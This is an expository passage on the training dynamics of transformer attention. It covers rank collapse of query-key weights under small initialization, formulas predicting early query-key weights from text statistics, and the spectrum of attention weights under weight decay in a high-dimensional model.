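Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, work out what happens when all the weights start very small. Attention is then nearly uniform, and the gradients of W_Q and W_K are tiny because each is proportional to the other matrix. The value and feed-forward weights learn first, and the value weights line up with a single direction. Once these other weights have nearly stopped changing, the query and key weights follow

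dW_Q/dt = FW_K and dW_K/dt = FᵀW_Q,

where F is a fixed matrix that depends on the data and the other weights.

Let f be a singular value of F with singular vectors u and v, and let a = uᵀW_Q and b = vᵀW_K. The equations become da/dt = fb and db/dt = fa. The sum a + b grows like e^(ft) while the difference shrinks, so a and b approach the same vector c. The direction with the largest f soon dominates. For example, a direction with f = 1 outgrows one with f = 0.8 by a factor of about 55 after 20 units of time. Eventually W_Q is close to uc and W_K is close to vc, with c written as a row. These rank-one matrices share c, although W_Q and W_K started out independent. The trace of W_QK then has the same sign as the dot product of u and v, so this process can produce a positive or a negative diagonal.

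Chen and Luo derive this sequence for a one-layer model that sorts inputs into two classes. They also saw it in a two-layer transformer trained on WikiText without the usual normalization of token vectors. The sequence doesn't describe how GPT-2 small ends up, since most of its heads still use nearly all of their 64 directions. Collapse may be a temporary stage, or it may require smaller starting weights than GPT-2's.

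*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) predicts the query-key weights early in training from statistics of the training text. The model has only attention layers and learns W_QK directly as one matrix, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. After s steps with learning rate η, each set of weights is approximately a constant times a matrix of text statistics.

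| Weights | Approximate constant | Value at sη = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | sη | 0.03 |
| Value | (sη)²/2 | 0.00045 |
| Query-key | (sη)⁴/8 | 0.0000001 |

The statistics for the output weights record which tokens directly follow which. The statistics for the query-key weights combine this with how often one token appears anywhere before another. As in Chen and Luo's account, the query-key weights are learned last, even though here they form a single matrix.

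The proof guarantees the query-key formula only at the very beginning of training. For texts of 256 tokens, the bound on the error exceeds the predicted weights once sη passes about 0.00004 times the size of the statistics matrix. Beyond that point, the evidence is experimental. Im and colleagues report that the formulas closely match the weights of an attention-only model trained on natural text, even after the early stage, and that the predicted features correlate with the behaviour of a practical language model. Their theory doesn't separate W_Q from W_K, so it can't explain how the two become linked.

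*Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* describes the end of training instead. It assumes that queries and keys share one matrix W, that token vectors are Gaussian, and that the correct attention scores come from a known matrix S₀. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared entries of W, which equals the sum of the singular values of WWᵀ. This penalty removes weak directions completely instead of only shrinking them. Apart from an overall scale, the trained WWᵀ has the same eigenvalues as

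S₀ + δZ − εI

after all negative eigenvalues become zero. Here Z is a symmetric random matrix with eigenvalues between −2 and 2, δ is the noise from limited data, and ε increases with weight decay.

Suppose S₀ has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 3 and δ is 1. The noise raises this eigenvalue to 3.33 and adds a bulk between −2 and 2. If ε is 2, only the learned direction remains, with an eigenvalue of 1.33. If ε is 1, the learned direction has an eigenvalue of 2.33, and about 20% of the noise directions also remain, as a bulk between 0 and 1. With more data, δ falls and weaker directions of S₀ emerge from the noise one after another. If the eigenvalues of S₀ follow a power law, the trained spectrum can develop a heavy tail that reflects the task and not just the training method.

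The theory closely matches simulations with token vectors of 100 to 400 numbers and texts of only two tokens. For real transformers, the paper claims only qualitative agreement, such as a bulk with outliers. Deleting random-looking parts of trained weight matrices can reduce a language model's performance, even though the bulk in the simplified model is pure noise and could be removed without harm.
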